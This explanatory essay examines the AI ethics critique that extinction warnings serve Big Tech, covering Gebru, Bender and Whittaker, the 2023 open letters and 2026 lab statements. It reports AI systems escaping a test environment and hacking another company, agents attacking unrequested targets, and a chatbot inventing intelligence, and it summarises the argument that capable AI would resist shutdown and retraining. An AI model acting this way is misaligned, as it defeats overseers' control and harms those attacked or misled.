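# The AI ethics critique that extinction narratives serve Big Tech

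## What does the critique claim, and what is it reacting to?

A group of researchers and advocates, mostly on the political left, argue that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence benefit the companies that build it. The best known of these AI ethics critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's research team on AI ethics; Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. They criticize the "extinction narrative", which here means any public talk, correct or not, that presents AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They would rather the public focused on present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour, military misuse and environmental damage.

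The critique concerns two overlapping groups of companies. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Big Tech means the largest technology corporations: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet both hold stakes in Anthropic, so anything that raises a lab's standing tends to raise the value of a corporation that owns or has invested in it.

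### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses one starts from how developers train models. They reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing out a model's goals line by line, so the goals it picks up may differ from the ones they intended. This difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system more capable than people would have reason to resist being switched off or retrained, since either would keep it from its goals. It would also have reason to gather money, computers and influence, which help with almost any goal. If it planned and hacked well enough, nobody could stop it, and humanity might die out as a side effect. Many who accept the argument expect the dangerous step to come when AI systems do most of the work of designing their own successors.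 They expect this process, known as recursive self-improvement, to lead to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence.

### Two fields

People who work on that problem and people who work on present harms mostly belong to different fields, with different founders and funders. AI safety began among philosophers and a small online community in the 2000s, well before any system existed that could worry them. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide readership in 2014. Much of the field's funding came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good. AI ethics grew out of the study of software already used in courts, hiring and policing. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.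 The field took its methods from work like this, in which researchers find a system in use, measure whom it fails and name the company.

Differing values deepened the disagreement. Some safety researchers and many of their donors hold to longtermism, the view that the wellbeing of future generations matters so much that securing humanity's survival comes before nearly everything else. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, which is hostile to longtermism, reports that critics trace the view's roots to the eugenics movement and see it as a diversion from the real problems of language models. A person can fear extinction without any view about the far future, since a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are alive now. But critics were already suspicious of longtermism before the first famous open letter appeared, which partly explains why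 they reacted to it so angrily.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

That letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and reported in newspapers a week later. The institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) described it as one of the most vocal advocates of AI regulation. The signers called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. Meanwhile, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce, and policymakers would create new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

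The letter's concerns went beyond extinction, with questions ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". To support its opening sentence, on the profound risks of AI, the letter cites Bostrom's book in the same footnote as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on language models by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. Bender objected that nothing in her paper concerned AI that was too powerful.

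More than 1,100 people initially signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive. By August 2026, it had 31,810 signatures. Many leaders of the frontier labs did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Meyer recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

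Altman did sign the next text, a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers the heads of three frontier labs (Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI. It also notes that no leader of Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signers on the first day.

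Labs that obeyed the pause letter would have lost half a year of work on their main product, while the extinction statement made no demands. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he hoped the statement would prompt further thought about policy, and that longer statements lose their message because people object to small details. Meyer, however, thought the lack of detail had been "a big draw" for Altman and for Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who could play up the power of their technology without limiting their own options. The press release calls it crucial to deal with harms that people already feel, but the widely circulated statement doesn't mention them.

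### The warnings of July to September 2026

Three years later, the warnings came from lower in the labs' ranks, after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. A week later, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools"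 that would make a deliberate pace possible.

The 29 July copy of the letter has 1,171 signers, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements approving of it, and Meta declined to comment. The signers asked only for the means to slow down later, not for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Several news reports overstated this by describing the letter as a call for a slowdown. The letter doesn't mention extinction, though some of the personal comments attached to it come closer. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and of what people must do "to survive".

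Extinction returned to the headlines on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. In a thread on X, reproduced at length in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He complained that the labs' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that he had not called that work fake. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people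 can supervise it, but told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction" (quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment research is meant to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger said that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also called the risk from present models low. A summary box in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly attributes the estimate to Anthropic, while the news report underneath correctly attributes it to Hubinger. The news site Zeteo collected similar posts from staff at OpenAI,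 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reported that Hinton had told the BBC that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate.

Within days Anthropic's chief executive published an essay of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and he gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. And in the OpenAI incident, whose victim was the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. His plan has three steps:

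- every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way
- democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it

None of this amounts to a halt. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation including audits and speed limits on self-improvement, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

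Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how the proposal was received. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed it. President Trump rejected it, and China's *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Others saw it as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. The timing encouraged that interpretation, as did the company's decision in February to remove a pledge from its safety charter that it would halt development if it could not control the risks.

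### The three claims

Amodei writes in the essay that Anthropic's work on risk and regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because an agency that depends on an industry for expertise, data and staff can come to see the problem as the industry does.

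AI ethics critics make three claims about extinction narratives, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. The distraction claim is that these narratives draw attention, money or regulation away from present harms. The inflation claim is that they make AI seem more capable than it is. The indispensability claim is that they make the leading firms seem necessary for regulating AI.

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. The inflation claim applies his idea to talk of extinction. The indispensability claim resembles an argument from the political right, where libertarians say the warnings are meant to bring regulation that protects incumbents from start-ups and from open models, which anyone can download and run.

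The texts do not fit the claims equally well. The pause letter says that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", which does little to make those leaders seem indispensable. Amodei's plan is a more plausible case, because it relies on frontier companies to give evaluators access and to negotiate limits among themselves.

### Intention, effect and truth

Arguments about extinction warnings often conflate what the speakers intend, what effect their words have, and whether the words are true. Bender combined all three when she answered the extinction statement by tweeting that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from their practices. In one sentence, she attributed a motive to them, described an effect, and implied that the danger was fake.

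Speakers' intentions, the effects of their warnings, and the truth of those warnings each need a different kind of evidence. What a speaker says in private, or gives up in order to speak, is evidence of intention. Coxon insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. If so, that is some reason to think him sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right about superintelligence. Effects show up in news coverage, research budgets and statutes, and even a sincere warning can have bad effects. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on how these systems work and how fast they improve, and a company's share price isn't evidence of either. Alberto called it irrelevant whether Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, and took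 Amodei's worries at face value to look for flaws in the plan.

As worded above, the critics' three claims are all about the effects of the warnings, so they could be true even if nobody is lying. Two of them could hold even if the danger were real, because a true warning can still draw attention away from other concerns and give influence to the firms that issue it. The claim that warnings make AI seem more capable than it is is harder to separate from the question of whether they are true. Showing this requires some account of how capable AI is, and its capabilities have changed a good deal since 2023.

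## How do Gebru, Bender and Whittaker each make the case?

Gebru, Bender and Whittaker agree that extinction narratives help the AI companies, but for different reasons. Gebru looks at who paid for AI research and what those donors believed. Bender, a linguist, looks at what a language model does with words. Whittaker looks at who owns the data and the computers. People tend to treat their arguments as the same because Gebru and Bender have written together and Whittaker has defended Gebru in public.

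### Gebru: ideology and money

Gebru made her case before either of the famous open letters of 2023. Wired published her essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Less than three weeks earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors.

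Gebru traces the race to build ever larger language models to effective altruism. In her account, effective altruists concluded that the world's most pressing problem was to stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at nearly everything, from exterminating humanity. They also thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they had to make sure it turned out well, which Gebru likens to creating a benevolent god instead of a devil. Wealthy sympathisers, including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 for this purpose. Five years later the company released GPT-3, which set off the race. Competition then weakened safeguards, she argues. OpenAI had restricted the sharing of photorealistic faces made with its image generator, but lifted the restriction after start-ups such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic".

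Gebru argues that the same donors decided what researchers worked on. Anthropic had raised $704 million the year before, mostly from effective altruist billionaires. Bankman-Fried's charity was sponsoring an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. She had never seen such a sum in any academic discipline.

People who feared AI helped found and finance the labs that now lead in building it, and Altman has confirmed part of this history. He wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that AI could wipe out humanity, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

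The later steps in Gebru's argument are weaker. Her examples of harmful products come from Meta and Stability AI, neither of which had any evident connection to effective altruism at the time. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took down the public demonstration after three days because researchers had used it to generate articles on the benefits of suicide and of eating crushed glass. Google had invented the architecture behind large language models in 2017 and was building big ones for its own commercial purposes. Rivalry between companies might have produced much the same race even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Wired essay objected that, although investors in AI had also paid for safety research, Gebru was wrong to infer that the research served their financial interests. The commenter also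 thought that effective altruists could best refute her by working on the harms she lists.

#### The TESCREAL bundle

The essay doesn't explain why people who dread a technology would hurry to build it. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, took up this question in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, spells out the acronym on its page *TESCREAL* as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism.

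Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives and new abilities, and the extropians were an early, fairly libertarian group of them. Singularitarians expect machines smarter than humans to bring a sudden break in history. Cosmists, in the modern sense, hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. The rationalists are the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience, because listing the connections of every person in the paper to these movements had become unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for example, had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists and had helped found longtermism.

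The bundle explains the puzzle by combining utopia and extinction in one picture of the future. If AGI could end death and let civilisation spread to the stars, getting it right would justify almost any sacrifice, and a mistake would mean losing everything. A believer therefore has reason both to build AGI and to fear it, and a strong reason to care who builds it first.

Gebru and Torres trace this outlook to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose followers hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some of the links are personal. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Other links concern ideas, above all the habit of ranking people by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that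 less talented people might have more children, as a threat, although he expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant. Gebru and Torres conclude that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that this produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

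Critics object that the acronym merges distinct traditions. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether the label is informative. Many effective altruists donate to malaria prevention and have no particular interest in AGI. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a mocking attack on Gebru, accuses her of portraying men who spent their careers warning about AGI as men obsessed with building it. Despite the hostile tone, the objection has force. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, while Altman pays for larger and larger ones, and a category that contains both men can't explain why they want opposite things. In the paper's defence, a summary by Globaia notes that the paper concerns the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to those ideologies. That makes the thesis more modest but harder to test,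 since no individual's beliefs could count against it.

The eugenic ancestry, even where Gebru and Torres have it right, is evidence about the values of the people who want AGI, but it has little bearing on what their systems could do. The remedy Gebru and Torres propose doesn't depend on it either. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, so that they can develop safety protocols for each. An engineer can test a speech recogniser on its intended job and find out whom it fails, but nobody can write such a test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru's favourite example in the Wired essay is Te Hiku Media, which makes language technology to revive te reo Māori, under a licence that gives Māori the first benefit from their own data.

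#### The coded message

Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asked Gebru how AI had come to dominate politics. Gebru answered that the billionaires who fund AI have talked about extinction for as long as they have been involved in it, and that they write another letter every few years. In 2015 she had asked Musk why he didn't worry about climate change instead. He told her that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could.

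She finds a "coded message" in the mixture of promises and threats, which is that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine god, and that there will be an apocalypse if the public makes the mistake of letting anyone else control it. Anthropic has long made a similar argument openly to justify its existence, saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Her reading fits less well with people who want nobody to build powerful AI. Coxon, for example, had raised the idea of a temporary ban and had no company of his own to present as the exception.

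Gebru also told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were stepping up the rhetoric because of their coming stock market flotations and the defence contracts they wanted. Immediately afterwards, she said they were using it as an excuse not to float. Both could be true at different times, but if her theory fits whether or not the companies float, neither outcome supports it. Her evidence about who funded the labs, and why, is much better than her evidence about the timing of their rhetoric.

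She agreed with Duran that these men "want to save the world" and doesn't regard the whole thing as a cynical trick, but she expects them to escape responsibility while they do it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as "superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws.

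### Bender: form without meaning

Bender's argument rests on a distinction between form and meaning and does not depend on billionaires' interest in longtermism. She and Alexander Koller set out the distinction in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds in the air. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, in particular what a speaker is trying to get across. A language model learns by predicting words in text, so it has only form to learn from. Bender and Koller concluded that it therefore cannot learn meaning.

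They illustrated this with a clever octopus. Two people, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and studies the patterns until it can answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and doesn't know what either word refers to, so it can't give useful advice.

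#### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

In 2021 Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell applied the distinction to the language models that companies were then competing to enlarge. They wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities learned from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They called it a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by chance. The text seems coherent because readers are used to fluent sentences coming from a person, so they supply an intention that isn't there.

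In one of their examples of the harm this does, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. A worse program might have produced gibberish and made the police suspicious, but this one produced a fluent phrase with no sign that it was wrong.

Other dangers come from the size of the models. Text scraped from the internet over-represents the people who post the most, and filters meant to remove pornography also remove pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves. When a dataset is too large for anyone to document, nobody can say what a model has learned from it. The four researchers also considered the environmental harm, and asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to bear the effects of a warming climate for the sake of English-language models. They cited an estimate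 that training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but David Patterson and colleagues at Google later calculated that the real amount was about 88 times smaller. Total emissions have still grown since then, because companies train and run so many more models.

The paper contains no argument about extinction, but it became part of the dispute because of what happened to it at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell worked. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) describes a last-minute video meeting in late November 2020 at which an executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru an order that left her in tears. According to Time's *Timnit Gebru*, she lost her job after refusing to take her name off the paper. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. For all three critics, the episode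 became the standard example of what happens when researchers criticise their own company's products.

#### Boosters and doomers

The four listed authors replied within days to the pause letter, which had cited their paper. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but thought that fear of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these. They wrote that harm from AI comes from what people and companies do: exploiting workers, taking data, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data, label machine-made content, and take responsibility for their products' output. They also blamed longtermism for the letter's priorities, so their reply combines Gebru's argument with Bender's.

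Bender made her case with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and research director at DAIR, in *Scientific American* in August 2023. They argued that the real dangers of AI are wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They also criticized the research that makes extinction seem plausible. Much of it, they argued, comes from companies or from academics those companies fund, and other scientists can't reproduce it because the companies keep the details secret. They added that the tests behind it often lack construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam, for example, was designed for people, and nobody has shown that it measures legal ability in a model that passes it.

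Their book *The AI Con* (2025) applies the same argument to the optimists. Boosters promise that AI will cure diseases and end drudgery, while doomers fear that it will kill everyone. Bender and Hanna think the two camps are much closer than they look, since both assume that all-powerful AI is coming and disagree only about how it will behave. If a chatbot is a machine for extruding synthetic text, as the book describes it, there is no reason to expect either outcome. Bender and Hanna would drop the term "AI" because it lumps together very different programs and makes them all sound more capable than they are. They advise readers to ask what a product automates, whose work went into it and who gets hurt when it fails. They also recommend refusing to use such products and making fun of them.

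Bender was still as critical in May 2026, when the BBC asked why AI companies want the public to be afraid of them. She called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and said the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

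Bender's argument is the most vulnerable of the three to technical results. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Inside it they found a record of which squares held which pieces, and when they altered the record, the model's choice of moves changed to match. The model had learned something about the board from the symbols alone. Othello is a tiny closed world in which the moves determine everything, so Bender can fairly answer that the result is little evidence about words such as "bear". But today's chatbots give sensible advice to people who ask about bears. Unlike the octopus, they have been trained on a great deal of text about bears. Many have also been trained on photographs and the results of running computer code, so the premise that a model has only text to learn from is out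 of date for them.

A larger problem is that Bender's conclusion doesn't follow from her linguistics alone. To get from "language models don't grasp meaning" to "warnings of extinction are baseless", she needs another premise, that a system without understanding can't become competent enough to be dangerous on that scale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so whether or not they understood language. Tests of what the systems do might establish her premise, but thought experiments about octopuses can't.

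### Whittaker: who owns the machines

Whittaker has a degree in literature and none in computer science. She joined Google in 2006 as a temporary worker, according to Prensa Libre's *Historias fantasmales sin base científica*. In late 2017 a colleague told her about Project Maven, a secret contract under which Google was developing AI for the US Department of Defense to pick out targets for drones. The project was meant to shorten the time between a machine flagging a target and somebody deciding to fire, which also left less time for deliberation. Thousands of employees joined her in opposing it. Google gave up the contract, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took it over. In 2018 she also helped to organise a walkout of about 20,000 staff over other grievances, mainly sexual harassment.

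#### "The Steep Cost of Capture"

She turned this experience into a theory in a 2021 article, "The Steep Cost of Capture". Most histories of modern AI treat 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs. Whittaker points out that the basic methods were already decades old. The supply of data and computing power had grown, and the companies that had spent the 2000s collecting data on their users had more of both than anyone else. She argues that AI became the dominant approach in computing because it suited the data and computing power those companies already owned.

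University researchers then had to go to the same firms for data, cloud computing and grants, and many took jobs there while keeping their professorships. Whittaker compares this to the Cold War, when US military money shaped what American scientists studied. She argues that academics who depend on a company learn which questions to avoid, and she cites Google's treatment of Gebru as a warning to others. She is wary of fixing this with a national cloud that would lend computing power to universities, because the government would probably rent the machines from the companies it hoped to counterbalance.

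Her history makes concentration sound more inevitable than it was. The winning network of 2012 ran on two video game graphics cards, which a student could afford. The cost of competing rose later, as researchers discovered that larger models worked better, but it hasn't shut everyone out. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model close to OpenAI's best and let anyone download it. Whittaker doubts that releases like this spread power very far. With David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, she argued in *Nature* in 2024 that an "open" model still leaves its users dependent on a few firms for the chips, cloud computing and software tools they need to use it.

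The other half of the argument is about data. In a 2023 talk, Whittaker said that AI "requires the surveillance business model" (Maruccia, *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss*). She meant that companies train their systems on data they gathered by watching people, then sell the systems to employers, governments and border guards who want to watch people. Many badly paid workers check the data and rate the outputs, and may later have the finished systems used on them. She doesn't object to every use of machine learning. Signal itself uses a small model that runs on the user's phone to blur faces in photographs.

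#### The dispute with Hinton

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and warned that AI might soon surpass human intelligence and destroy humanity. CNN asked him about Gebru, who had lost her job at Google more than two years before. He replied that the concerns of critics like her were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over.

Whittaker found it stunning that anyone could say this about harms that fall mostly on women, black people, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She took Hinton to mean that those harms did not threaten his own existence. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t consciousness*, she also resented the admiration he was getting for his late repentance. When others were trying to organise against the harms, she said, "I didn't see any solidarity or any action".

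Hinton and Whittaker were using "existential" in different senses. Hinton meant a danger that threatens the whole species, while Whittaker meant one that can destroy a person's life or a community. A wrongful arrest may be existential in her sense but not in his. Her complaint about Hinton's silence is fair, because he was a famous scientist with little to lose, but he could have been a poor colleague to Gebru and still be right about the danger from AI.

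A few weeks later, she said in futurezone's *Eine KI, die die Menschheit ausrottet* that his warning was implicit advertising for the companies because it made their systems look more powerful and important. AI is a set of products belonging to firms like Microsoft and Google, the only ones with enough data and computing power to build it, but people imagine it as a frightening scientific discovery. Because a discovery has no owner to hold responsible, describing AI as one hides the companies that own it.

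In that interview she accused Hinton of deliberately diverting attention from the urgent dangers. She then allowed that some people who warn of extinction may believe what they say, but said that they still feed the advertising machine. This concession strengthens her argument, which no longer depends on knowing what Hinton was thinking. The argument is weaker where she adds that there is no evidence AI could become conscious. Warnings of extinction rest on what a system can do and what it pursues, and a machine with no inner life could be dangerous on both counts.

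#### Ghost stories

Mohan (2026) interviewed Whittaker for the BBC in October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation (*Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*). In the Spanish version, in Prensa Libre, Whittaker accepts that the risk from AI is very real, but dismisses the idea of AI turning on humanity as ghost stories with no scientific basis, told by overexcited young people. She says the immediate danger is that people use the technology carelessly.

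Whittaker's chief example comes from a CNN report. A chatbot used by US intelligence allegedly made up information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and the United States prepared a military response. She said that nobody should call a system superintelligent if it invents facts and almost starts a war. She also blamed Maven and out-of-date intelligence for a US missile strike on a school in Iran earlier in the year. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. When the interview appeared, the US military had not released the findings of its investigation.

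If the report about the ship is accurate, it supports her point that a stupid system in a powerful institution can be more dangerous than a clever one in a laboratory. It also brings her position closer to that of the people she criticises. The extinction statement of 2023 compared AI to nuclear war, and many of its signers would count a chatbot's part in starting a war between two nuclear powers as a risk from AI. But she rejects the scenario they stress most, in which the machine is too intelligent for anyone to control.

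She is less interested in proving this than in getting people to act on it. "Being right is not a strategy," she said at *What is AI?*, an event held by the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded. She wants people to make much bolder demands about the world they want, including the right not to spend their working lives editing ChatGPT's output. She told futurezone that a first step would be for the public to learn where these systems already make decisions about people, and from what data. Companies keep both secret for business reasons.

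### Harm, cause and remedy

| | Main harm | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Products that hurt marginalised groups, and power in the hands of a few billionaires | A utopian ideology with a great deal of money behind it | Systems for defined tasks, and companies that answer for them under existing law |
| Bender | People trusting and acting on text that nobody meant | Hype that passes off word prediction as thought | Disclosure of data and methods, refusal and ridicule |
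| Whittaker | Surveillance, and automated decisions that people can't contest | A few firms' control of data and computing power | Organised workers, public demands, and openness about where the systems are in use |

If AI turned out to be as capable as Amodei says, Bender would have to revise her argument the most, because she denies that text prediction leads to anything close to that. Gebru could keep her account of the donors and their motives, but would have to withdraw her claim to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". Whittaker could keep her argument about ownership almost unchanged. She would have more reason to ask who had agreed to let a handful of companies control something far more powerful than a chatbot.

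## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Gebru, Bender and Whittaker all make the distraction claim in some form, and it has spread well beyond them. In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. A House of Lords committee also concluded that fears of apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Even Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved people's full attention.

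Few of these people explain how the distraction happens. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers offered an explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. A focus on rogue superintelligence could therefore distract regulators, the public and other researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

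The fact that attention is limited doesn't by itself show that extinction warnings draw it away from AI's present harms. The attention people give to extinction might come from subjects unrelated to AI. Fear of one danger from a technology can also make people ask about its other dangers, as a plane crash leads passengers to wonder about maintenance at every airline.

### The argument in premises

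Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction claim as a formal argument so that they could test each part. Most of them are philosophers. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. In slightly simplified wording, the argument runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
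   - it increases hype and investment
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
   - political leaders aim legislation at possible future developments
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

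The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either one. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. Executives were prominent among the signers of the extinction statement, but so were academics and others with no shares to protect. Executives have dominated policy debates in tobacco and energy too, usually by playing down the risks.

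Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies steer the conversation towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically false pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted people to discuss those risks. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to want more of it.

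They point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers.

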